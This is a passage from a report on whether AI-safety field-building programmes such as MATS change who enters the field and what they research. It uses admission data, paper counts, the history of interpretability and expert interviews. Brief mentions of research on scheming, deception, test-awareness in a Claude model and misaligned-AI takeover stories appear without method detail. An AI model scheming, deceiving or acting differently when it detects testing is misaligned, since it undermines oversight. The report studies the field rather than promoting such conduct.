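Selection can even produce a negative correlation between two traits among the people admitted. Suppose that coding skill and commitment to safety are unrelated among applicants, and that scores of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common for each. A programme that requires a total of at least 5 will admit people with a 2 and a 3, a 3 and a 2, or two 3s. The correlation among them is −0.5, because anyone with a 2 for one trait must have a 3 for the other. In the seventh and eighth MATS cohorts, fellows with better coding scores got lower ratings for "mission alignment", with correlations of −0.29 and −0.33. This may be because good programmers care less about safety, or because MATS admitted weaker programmers only when they cared a lot.

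Applications as a whole were a poor guide to how mentors would rate a fellow. According to the summary, they explained at most about 25% of the variation in ratings, although the table gives 34% for one cohort. Even the higher figures are probably too high, because with at least seven predictors and fewer than 70 fellows, pure noise would appear to explain more than a tenth of the variation. This is discouraging for anyone choosing fellows, but it helps anyone studying them, because if application scores predict little about who will do well, people on the waiting list are probably not much less able than people with offers.

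### The dispute over who gets in

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025. In the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said the admission standard had risen with every programme, and that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen consistently too. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs LessWrong, thought it obvious that the typical fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts.

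Habryka worries that as MATS becomes a route to well-paid jobs, it attracts people who meet its criteria well but have little interest in the risks. He would expect the acceptance rate to fall if he were right, so a falling rate isn't evidence against him. He suspected that mentors' ratings were rising because more mentors now looked only for machine-learning skill. Kidd largely agreed with this description of the mentors but saw it as a good thing. He attributed the change to a move from theoretical to empirical research, and said most of the mentors Habryka rates highly think strategy can be learned on the job.

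Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed with neither. He looks for people who want to understand intelligence deeply, and doesn't treat concern about human extinction as a key test of a technical researcher. Most of the projects at the latest MATS poster session seemed shallow to him. He partly blamed incentives, since a fellow's career benefits from something to show after three months, even if the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. His MATS profile, *Richard Ngo*, describes the work in his own stream as "highly abstract, philosophical and exploratory". For a recent cohort he chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking.

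The ratings only partly support Kidd. When he wrote, between the eighth and ninth cohorts, the latest average was slightly lower than the sixth cohort's. The ninth cohort then got the best ratings of the four. The analysis nevertheless calls the ratings "remarkably stable", and the averages are within 0.4 points of each other. But different mentors rated each cohort, and their expectations may have risen along with the fellows' ability.

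The ratings also can't show whether fellows have gained skill but lost understanding. Mentors gave separate marks for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation. A mentor pleased with a fellow's experiments may also give generous marks for safety knowledge.

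One commenter suggested that early cohorts were a little worse on average but more varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability averaged 0 among early fellows, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 0.3 among later fellows, with a standard deviation of 1. Then 2.3% of early fellows would score above 3, but only about 0.35% of later ones. If a few exceptional people do most of the important work, a programme could raise its fellows' average ability and still contribute less to the field.

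Following rejected applicants would help here too. Habryka would have a strong case if applicants who understood the risks but did badly on the coding test went on to do better safety research than the fellows. Ngo's complaint would be harder to test because paper counts don't measure depth. Experts would have to read the work without knowing which authors had been fellows.

### What a waiting-list study could detect

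Suppose MATS followed the 120 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list from summer 2026, and that about half of the people on the waiting list would be working in AI safety two years later. The smallest difference that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/120 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.) So if 50% of the waiting list went into AI safety, about 72% of the people with offers would have to do so. The next table uses the same formula for other effects.

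| True effect | Chance of detecting it with one cohort | Cohorts of this size needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 97% | 1 |
| 20 points | 73% | 2 |
| 10 points | 25% | 5 |
| 5 points | 10% | 19 |

A null result from a single cohort would therefore mean very little. A 10-point effect would be valuable, adding 12 people to the field for every 120 offers, but the study would miss it three times out of four. MATS planned three cohorts for 2026, so it could collect five in about two years if they were all as large as this one. Pooling several programmes, as Thomas-Walters suggests, would be quicker but would make it harder to judge any one of them.

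Adding more rejected applicants would help only a little. Even with an unlimited comparison group, the study could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 13 points, because there would still be only 120 people with offers. The extra applicants would also be less like the fellows.

Some people on the waiting list will get similar training anyway, by reapplying to MATS or joining a different fellowship. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, and that streams ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. If a quarter of the waiting list got equivalent training elsewhere, a true effect of 20 points would be measured as 15. The 15-point figure would be useful to someone deciding whether to fund MATS, given that the other fellowships exist, but 20 would be closer to the right number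 for someone deciding whether to fund fellowships at all.

Researchers could learn more from the same people by studying research direction. Everyone on the waiting list has already applied to particular streams, so researchers could measure how close each person's later work is to the agenda they applied for. With a continuous measure, 120 offers and 63 waiting-list places would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. If rejected applicants moved to other topics while fellows stayed, the fellowship would have affected research direction, even if both groups were equally likely to have safety jobs. At present, *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks only the papers of people who were admitted.

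### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

Economists who study other sciences have made the kinds of comparison that AI safety lacks. Kyle Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), estimated how much money it takes to move a scientist to a different topic. The US National Institutes of Health sets aside some of its grants for subjects it has chosen. Myers looked at which scientists applied for these grants and how far the subjects were from their earlier work. He found that even a small change of direction required a lot of funding. But the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which he thought might outweigh the extra cost.

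Many of these scientists had laboratories and staff built around one disease or method. A doctoral student in machine learning has much less to abandon and can often use the same code on a new question, so paying her to change topics probably costs less. Myers's result applies more directly to prizes and grants for professors, and is a reason to doubt the 2% shift in later research that CAIS assumed for its Trojan competition. However, a competition can also introduce researchers to a problem they had never considered, and the cost of paying people to change topics is little evidence about that effect.

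Training also seems able to change what people research. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (2021), by Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness, followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied to an NIH research training programme between 1965 and 1975. It compared participants with applicants who passed the first screening but didn't get in, adjusting for differences in their records. Participants were twice as likely to take a research-focused job after training, and went on to publish more and win more grants. The programme also had a lasting effect on what they studied, as they tended to do "translational" research, which connects laboratory findings to the treatment of patients.

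This study is close to one that MATS could do, but it had about 17 times as many people. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect from MATS. The NIH programme lasted years instead of 12 weeks. It also counted as military service during the Vietnam War, so many applicants had a strong reason to apply that had nothing to do with research, whereas most MATS applicants already want to work on AI safety. The comparison was not random, and interviewers may have noticed research talent that did not appear in the records, in which case part of the gap would be a selection effect.

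### Meetings, free data and near misses

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues report an experiment at Harvard Medical School that randomly assigned researchers interested in a new grant to 90-minute sessions where they shared their ideas. Being in the same session raised the chance that two researchers would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%. That is a 75% increase, but only 12 extra joint applications for every 10,000 pairs.

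For an event like FAR.AI's London workshop, the effect could be modest. If 200 people each had a proper conversation with 20 others, the resulting 2,000 pairs would produce two or three extra joint applications at Harvard's rate. A two-day workshop allows longer conversations, so the true figure might be higher. But the effect at Harvard was stronger between people in the same specialism, whereas field-builders often hope to connect people from different ones. A joint application also doesn't mean either researcher changed topic.

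*Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science* (2020), by Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan, provides better evidence on the direction of research. They studied what happened when images from NASA's Landsat satellites became cheaper and easier to share, matching about 24,000 papers to nearly 3,000 places on Earth. Better access led to more and better research, and it helped scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions most. Newcomers often studied neglected regions near their homes and introduced new topics.

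This suggests that free computing could also broaden what people study, especially if it reaches researchers who previously had none. However, the CAIS cluster now accepts new outside applicants only if they already have a safety grant. Computing is also harder to share than data, since any number of scientists can use the same satellite picture, but a GPU running one group's experiment is unavailable to everyone else.

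Two of the studies that Thomas-Walters recommends as models used admission cut-offs. In one, Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee (2018) studied a programme for new companies in Chile. Cash and office space alone had no detectable effect on companies that barely qualified for them, but companies did better when the programme added teaching and mentoring. The result may not carry over to research careers, but it is a reason to test the parts of a fellowship separately, since a stipend and a compute budget might achieve little without mentoring.

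Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early-career grant with those who narrowly missed. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding, a difference of about €180,000, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants. If rejection has the same effect in AI safety, as Open Philanthropy feared in 2015, some of the difference measured in a waiting-list study would come from discouragement among the people turned away, and the fellowship could look effective even if it added nobody to the field.

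## Counts of researchers and papers, and the case of interpretability

Even without a comparison group for any single programme, we can look for effects across the whole field. If the programmes have added many researchers, the field should have grown, and if they have changed what people study, the mix of topics should have shifted towards the ones they promoted. The field's size and mix of topics have both changed a great deal since 2020, but so has almost everything else about AI, which makes it hard to tell how much the programmes contributed.

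### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed recent estimate, about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the total grew by about 40% a year.

McAleese listed organisations and estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He calls the numbers intuitive guesses. To draw a growth curve, he assumed that every organisation had always been its 2025 size, so Google DeepMind counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. The curve shows about 50 technical researchers in 2015. A reader who was in the field at the time guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Because the early counts are inflated, the 21% annual growth he fitted to the technical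 workforce is probably too low.

The figures may overstate the rise since 2022, because some of it comes from organisations that existed in 2022 but weren't on the earlier list. In the 2025 table, the non-technical organisations founded by the end of 2022 have a total of 294 staff. Either they nearly tripled in size after the 2022 count of 100, or that count missed many of their staff. The newer list also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which a narrow definition of AI safety would leave out.

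Readers disputed the counts in both directions. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese always revised past years upwards and suggested he was still undercounting by 50% to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But a reader of his 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, said that CSET, a Washington think tank, had well under ten researchers focused on safety, and the 2025 table lists 20.

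McAleese does not appear to have published an update for 2026. Anyone updating his count would have to decide whether to include fellows. His table lists 20 workers at MATS, although it had 98 fellows in summer 2025. The estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish safety fellowships in 2026 is about twice his total for the entire field.

### How the definition changes the number of papers

Counts of papers have a similar problem. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University explains in *How we define AI safety* that the field has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories, so everyone who counts papers has to define it first. ETO chose a very broad definition for *Still a drop in the bucket*. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), searched conference papers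 for keywords and had a language model check the matches. Language models read every title and abstract for Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) and the online post *How much of ML research is about AI safety*.

| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles, 2018–2023 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 45,000 articles, 2% of AI research |
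| *Mind the Gap!* | Conference papers | Alignment, but also general robustness, uncertainty and explainability | 2,874 papers purely on safety |
| Silva | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 2,182 papers, rising from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Safety of the most advanced systems, and misalignment | 2,328 papers, rising from 0.3% to 8.3% |

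These counts cover different venues and years, so the totals aren't directly comparable. For a closer comparison, Silva looked at 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety and that were also in the ten-conference collection. Only 27% of them met Silva's definition of safety. The rest went into categories for reliability and explanation (31%), general machine learning (32%) and ethics (10%).

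The definition can also make the count grow. Silva classifies a paper on attacks against a narrow image-recognition model as reliability, but a paper on attacks against a language model as safety. A researcher who studies attacks would therefore enter the count by switching from image models to language models, as many did once language models became the centre of the field. Ruth's work on how vision models cope with corrupted images would not have counted, though a similar paper on chatbots might have. In Silva's data, the groups of topics that include attacks, defences and alignment training rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Some of that rise probably comes from researchers who kept studying the same questions but switched to a different type of model.

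Few of these papers are about the dangers that safety funders talk about most. Silva found only 28, or 1.3%, on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. More researchers may study these topics than the count suggests, because safety organisations publish much of their work as reports, preprints and blog posts. A rising share of safety papers at conferences is weak evidence that programmes have moved researchers towards these topics.

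### Growth with several possible causes

Safety research began to grow well before the recent boom. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a marked increase from 2015, the year of the first large grants programme. Deep learning was also spreading quickly then, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which dates the growth from 2016, assumes that deep learning was part of the cause.

The steepest rise in Silva's series came later, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Researchers would have written many of the 2024 papers in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT. Britain's AI safety institute also opened in 2023, and McAleese counts 75 staff there across his two lists. The British institute, its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office together account for 85 of the 195 non-technical jobs at organisations founded after 2022. Companies were hiring too. Any of these changes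 could have raised the number of safety papers even without charity-funded fellowships.

ETO's *AI safety* data imply about 56,000 articles between 2019 and 2024, with growth extending well beyond the places where most programmes operate. Over that period, the annual number of articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. Fellowships in Berkeley and London are unlikely to explain the nearly sixteenfold increase in India. But ETO defines AI safety so broadly that many of these articles may have little to do with the risks the fellowships focus on.

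A more direct test is to look at who wrote the papers and whom they thanked. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the full text of safety papers for a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had a connection to one of them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Only 145 of the 945 additional papers, or about 15%, therefore had a known connection. McAleese's headcount supports this, since the technical workforce he counted doubled in three years, while Silva's count of papers roughly doubled every year.

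Among the connected papers, MATS was the leading organisation on 48, more than any other group, and 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy. The 15% figure could overstate what the organisations caused, because some of these papers would have existed anyway. It could also understate their effect, because the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations and could not detect a professor who took up the subject after a workshop or after reading a fellow's paper. The project had a grant from BlueDot Impact, one of the field's own institutions, which makes its finding that most growth came from outside those institutions a little more credible.

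### What researchers say they support

AI researchers' support for safety research grew before the number of papers rose sharply. In surveys of authors from leading machine-learning conferences by the research project AI Impacts, the share who thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The 2022 survey took place in the summer, before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't explain the 20-point rise.

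That makes field-building a more plausible cause, but it does the same for six years of progress in AI and news coverage of it. Gates's 2022 interviews also suggest that supporting more safety research is much easier than doing it.

### Did the loss of FTX's money leave a mark?

If philanthropic money was driving growth, the collapse of FTX in November 2022 should have slowed it. McAleese's tables allow a rough check because they list the year each organisation began.

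| Year founded | Technical organisations | Non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

The number of new technical organisations fell by four in 2023 and recovered the next year. The counts are so small that the fall could easily be chance. The non-technical side grew throughout, partly because governments were opening institutes.

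This is weak evidence that the lost money didn't matter. Someone compiling a list in 2025 would probably miss a project that ran out of money in early 2023, and the only closures McAleese records are from 2024. Since he assumes a constant size for each organisation, his data can't show staff cuts either. ChatGPT also came out the month FTX collapsed, so the interest it created could have hidden a real loss. A better test would trace the Future Fund's recipients and compare those who had received all their money with those still waiting for some of it.

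### How mechanistic interpretability grew

Mechanistic interpretability has a better-documented history than most safety topics, so it is a good case for asking who or what changed a research direction. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, whose team at OpenAI studied image-recognition models. Most interpretability research on such models used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's answer, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish his team's work from that research.

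Some of the team moved to Anthropic and began to study language models. One of their best-known results, from 2022, explains how a model can continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Components called induction heads find an earlier "A" and make the model more likely to repeat whatever followed it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | University researchers study the inner workings of language models and start a workshop, BlackboxNLP |
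| March 2020 | Olah's team at OpenAI begins its "Circuits" series |
| 2021 | Anthropic researchers begin a similar series on language models; MATS starts that winter |
| 2022 | Anthropic describes induction heads; Neel Nanda writes a popular guide to the field |
| Winter 2022–23 | Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit, runs an interpretability bootcamp |
| 2023 | The community begins to publish at academic conferences; Anthropic reports promising results from sparse autoencoders |
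| 2024 | A mechanistic interpretability workshop takes place at ICML |

Interpretability research had been held back because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders address this by describing the activity of many neurons as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

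Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In McAleese's table, 122 of the 604 active technical staff work in groups he classifies under interpretability. The 122 include all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers, some of whom work on other topics.

In Silva's data on conference papers, however, research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, even as it grew from about 19 papers to more than 400. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* instead shows robustness as the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The two counts define robustness research differently, and there were so few safety papers in 2020 that counting a few dozen more or fewer would change the ranking.

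Training programmes supplied some of the new researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 50 MATS fellows (MATS, *Neel Nanda*), or about 8% of everyone who has taken part in the programme.

Grants paid for university research and teaching. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University* records a grant of $116,072 for mechanistic interpretability in September 2023. Its *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records a larger grant of $737,000 over two years for research led by Atticus Geiger, free course materials and a mentoring programme. Geiger had published work on the inner workings of neural networks by 2020, so the grant did not lead him to the subject. If it changed anyone's research direction, it was more likely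 that of the people he taught.

### Did company leaders and grantmakers drive it?

Dan Hendrycks of CAIS thinks interpretability gets more attention than it has earned. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that its track record should decide how much it gets, rather than mainly "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". This implies that those leaders and grantmakers are the main influence now, but the essay contains no evidence about grants or hiring. It mostly discusses disappointing results. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a large model involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

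Hendrycks also recommends a competing approach, representation engineering, which he helped to develop. He gives another reason for interpretability's popularity, which is that mathematically minded researchers like the idea of a complete, mechanistic explanation. Such researchers might have chosen interpretability regardless of Anthropic's view of it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history gives his claim some support. They write that Anthropic's work often sets the agenda for others, and that its 2023 results prompted a rush of papers on sparse autoencoders. Companies can also influence what gets researched by lending mentors to fellowships, and they have more reason to do so if the topic is useful to them or produces research that other engineers respect.

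People may instead have joined because the research was working and they could see how to contribute. Induction heads were a specific, checkable finding about how language models work. Much of the early research used small models, so a student with little computing power could finish a project in a few months. The topic would also suit a 12-week fellowship, even if nobody running the fellowship preferred it.

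University research on language supports this explanation. BlackboxNLP was one of the most popular workshops at its field's conferences from its first year, 2018, before Olah coined his term and Anthropic existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe link this growth to the spread of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made many people want to know how such models worked.

### How academics joined

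When mechanistic researchers moved from images to language, they entered a subject these academics had been studying for years. Until mid-2023 the mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums, chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, so a lot of academics didn't know it existed. Once they began to publish at conferences, academics complained that they were reinventing old methods. A paper on representation engineering by Hendrycks and his colleagues drew this complaint.

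Many academics nevertheless began to call their own work "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to the newcomers' energy, money and eager students, which gave professors who needed students or grants good reason to use the term that students and funders were looking for. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the same clash but says that academics have not widely adopted the term.

If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, the academics changed their vocabulary more than their research direction. They had already used causal experiments and studied individual neurons, so their change of label would appear as growth in a count of "mechanistic" papers. People who came from outside the subject, often because they were worried about AI risk, were more likely to have changed direction.

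### DeepMind's change of emphasis

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the method did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. But a month later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for more interpretability research.

By December, Google DeepMind's team had gone further. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a move away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety problems on which researchers can measure progress. Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. A simple technique, adjusting the model's internal activity to change its behaviour, had been more effective than complicated ones. The team also called on researchers in other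 companies and universities to take the same approach.

The change shows that poor results can redirect a company's research, even when the person in charge helped to found the field. This weakens the idea that leaders' enthusiasm alone keeps the field going. But it also shows how much influence a few people have, because Nanda's change of mind affects the fellows he mentors as well as his own staff. Disappointment in 2025 also doesn't explain why people joined the field in 2022.

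### What the dates favour

Grantmakers probably did not start the surge, because university researchers were already studying the inside of language models, and Olah's team had begun its series more than a year before MATS existed. New organisations also tended to form after research results. Six of the ten interpretability groups in McAleese's table date from 2024, the year after Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders.

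The influence of company leaders is harder to rule out, because the results that attracted people came from Anthropic, whose leaders were promoting interpretability. A student who entered the field in 2023 could have been drawn by the findings, by Anthropic's reputation or by the prospect of a job there, and the timing would be the same in each case.

Programmes probably had their largest effect on research direction between 2021 and mid-2023. A doctoral student in another subject was unlikely to come across research that appeared mainly on specialist forums and private chat servers, and a bootcamp or a mentor was one of the few ways into the field. By 2024, such a student could discover mechanistic interpretability at an ordinary machine-learning conference, so an extra fellowship place in the subject probably made less difference.

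## Ethnography, interviews and the charge of insularity

Counting papers can show that a topic grew, but to learn how a student who joined a reading group came to believe that the topic mattered, researchers have to study what the community does and interview its members. Work of this kind on AI safety suggests that a programme may change what people study by bringing them into a group that already agrees on which questions are worth asking, an effect that placement figures don't measure. Critics, including senior people in the field, worry that the group is too closed to notice its own mistakes.

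### A community that recruits while it does research

In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton published a qualitative study of AI safety as a culture in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists seems to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

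Ahmed's team argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority) have merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Many groups share only one of these. Statisticians, for example, share methods but disagree about morality. The summary from Princeton CITP, the policy centre where the authors worked, describes AI safety as a culture that combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. The authors think outsiders have to understand the culture before they can evaluate the claims.

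They study four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Each can recruit people and produce knowledge at once. Researchers publish on the forums where newcomers first read about the subject. A forecast that AI will soon match human experts is both a research result and a reason to change careers this year. Students can see from a paper what a good project looks like, and entrants can learn from a prize's rules which questions the organisers think are worth money. Someone who joins through one of these routes may then write the post or paper that attracts the next person. As the community publishes more, it becomes easier to find and looks more serious to funders.

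The article opens with an imaginary computer science student, similar to Ruth, who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. These experiences influence the student's choice of career. After taking a job building language models, the student spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

A prize can fit this pattern even when the organiser wants criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about the future of AI, partly to have those assumptions scrutinised. An entrant who thought the fund was wrong still had to learn its assumptions and argue about them in terms its judges would accept.

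Members of the community also take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring its ideas with them. In a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed used the same four sites to help explain how artificial general intelligence went from speculation to something that policymakers treat as inevitable.

### What a description can establish

If Ahmed and her colleagues are right, looking for the one programme that changed somebody's career is a mistake. Ruth may have met the same ideas on a forum, in a student group and through a careers adviser, so removing any one of the three would have changed nothing.

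But a description can't show how often this happens or separate influence from selection. To separate the two, someone would have to record newcomers' views and research plans when they arrive and again a year or two later. If the community shapes people, their views should move towards the group's over time, whereas if it mainly attracts the like-minded, their views should be similar to the group's from the start.

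A strong cycle of recruitment and research also would not show that the community's beliefs are false. Political scientists have used the term "epistemic community" for the atmospheric scientists whose work led to the treaty protecting the ozone layer, and those scientists were right about the danger.

The authors chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so we can't conclude from the study whether AI safety is more closed than other fields. Ahmed previously worked at the AI Now Institute, which focuses on AI's current effects on society. An outsider may notice habits that members take for granted, but may also be less inclined to find good reasons for them. Princeton CITP's announcement mentions that the group was also working on a second study, of how alignment researchers do their daily work. That study could supply some of the detail needed to check the first.

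Other evidence suggests that the cycle is far from closed. Most of the growth in safety papers at large conferences had no known connection to the field's own organisations or funders, and Google DeepMind's team moved away from a favoured interpretability method after disappointing results. The mechanism may fit the core of the field well but not most of its recent growth.

### What senior researchers called mistakes

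McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them, among other things, what big mistakes the field had made. FAR.AI, which runs the Alignment Workshops, published the results.

| Mistake | Respondents who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract argument | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
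| A part in the rise of the three leading AI companies | 5 |
| Too much deference to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglect of public outreach and government policy | 3 |

The counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean chose interviewees for seniority, variety of background and opinion, and how easily he could reach them. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and influential safety organisation that several respondents criticised.

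Those who called the field insular meant different things by it. Two wanted better relations with AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination. Two wanted more contact with universities, two complained of jargon, and two thought that people trained in mathematics and computing undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, objected to the assumption that there is an agreed list of "human values" for an AI system to learn. Social scientists think that norms arise from how people interact and that they change over time. She was therefore running experiments on whether AI agents can learn to work out a society's rules by observing it, rather than on how to make a system obey a fixed list.

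Evan Hubinger defended the early emphasis on theory, noting that no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on when MIRI did much of its abstract work. He thought the best work was now all empirical. So some of what looks like a closed community's bad research taste may have been a reasonable response to what researchers could do at the time.

The complaint about deference matters for field-building because it affects what the field gains from growing. Suppose n people estimate the danger of some design, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

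n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, 100 people count as 100 independent people, but with a correlation of 0.1 they count as about nine, and with 0.5 as about two. At 0.5, adding another 100 people who read the same authors would hardly improve the average. The extra people could still run useful experiments, but their agreement would be poor evidence that the field was working on the right problems. These values are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation in AI safety.

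McLean found more disagreement than he expected. For instance, seven respondents broadly accepted the usual story of a misaligned AI system taking over, and two explicitly rejected it. But he had picked people partly for their differences of opinion, so their answers can't show how varied the field is as a whole.

Some were harsh about the overall record. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Gleave runs field-building events, which makes the admission more striking than the same remark from an outside critic. It also shows that a person can hold this view and remain prominent in the field.

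### Few funders

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, collects many of the structural criticisms. Transformer has a reason to be gentle with Coefficient Giving, its main funder, so its criticism deserves some extra weight.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the AI safety money from the main private funders, based on its own figure and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figures for the others. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, its share will fall to about 57%, while its spending will almost triple. Both shares exclude government funding. A researcher whose idea does not appeal to one funder therefore has more alternatives than before, but may still find it safer to guess what that funder likes.

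Philanthropists also tend to have similar preferences. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly book chapter, describes their efforts as unusually focused on technical issues rather than social ones. In his interview with McLean, Richard Ngo listed several signs that the field seeks power, including secrecy, recruiting high-school students, and giving preference in jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk. He thought the field should try to earn legitimacy by being open and competent.

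The simplest reply to the charge of insularity is that few others would pay for the research. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have had limited interest in alignment research, so organisations turned to donors who were worried about AI. Funders have also paid people to disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays about its views on AI, which received 135 entries. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk that it had not funded, although it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute. This is better than ignoring critics, but the funder still chose which criticism to reward. Paid criticism also depends on the funder staying solvent, and after FTX's bankruptcy the prizes in the Future Fund's contest seemed very unlikely to be paid.

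### Other fields with few patrons

A new subject often depends on a small number of patrons. In the 1930s, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation directed much of its science funding towards applying physics and chemistry to biology, and in 1938 he called the subject "molecular biology". Historians have disagreed about whether he redirected the science or mainly supported people who were already moving that way. Funders of AI safety face the same question, and Weaver's case suggests that it is hard to answer even with decades of hindsight and open archives.

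AI itself is another example. From the early 1960s, the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded much of American AI research at a few universities, notably MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Several groups lost support in the 1970s when the agency turned towards projects with clearer military uses. But the professors kept their posts and went on teaching students, which helped the field survive the cuts. Researchers at a safety non-profit don't have that job security if its main donor leaves.

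Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare effective altruism's work on neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from cells, and AI safety. They find an ambition to direct the production of knowledge in all three, though people in the movement dispute what this should involve. On this account, effective altruist donors give money partly to change what experts study, so it is fair to judge them by whether they succeed.

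### Close personal ties

Transformer reports that funders, researchers and company staff in AI safety often share offices, friends and homes, especially around San Francisco and London. For example, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has hired people from AI companies and Coefficient Giving. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

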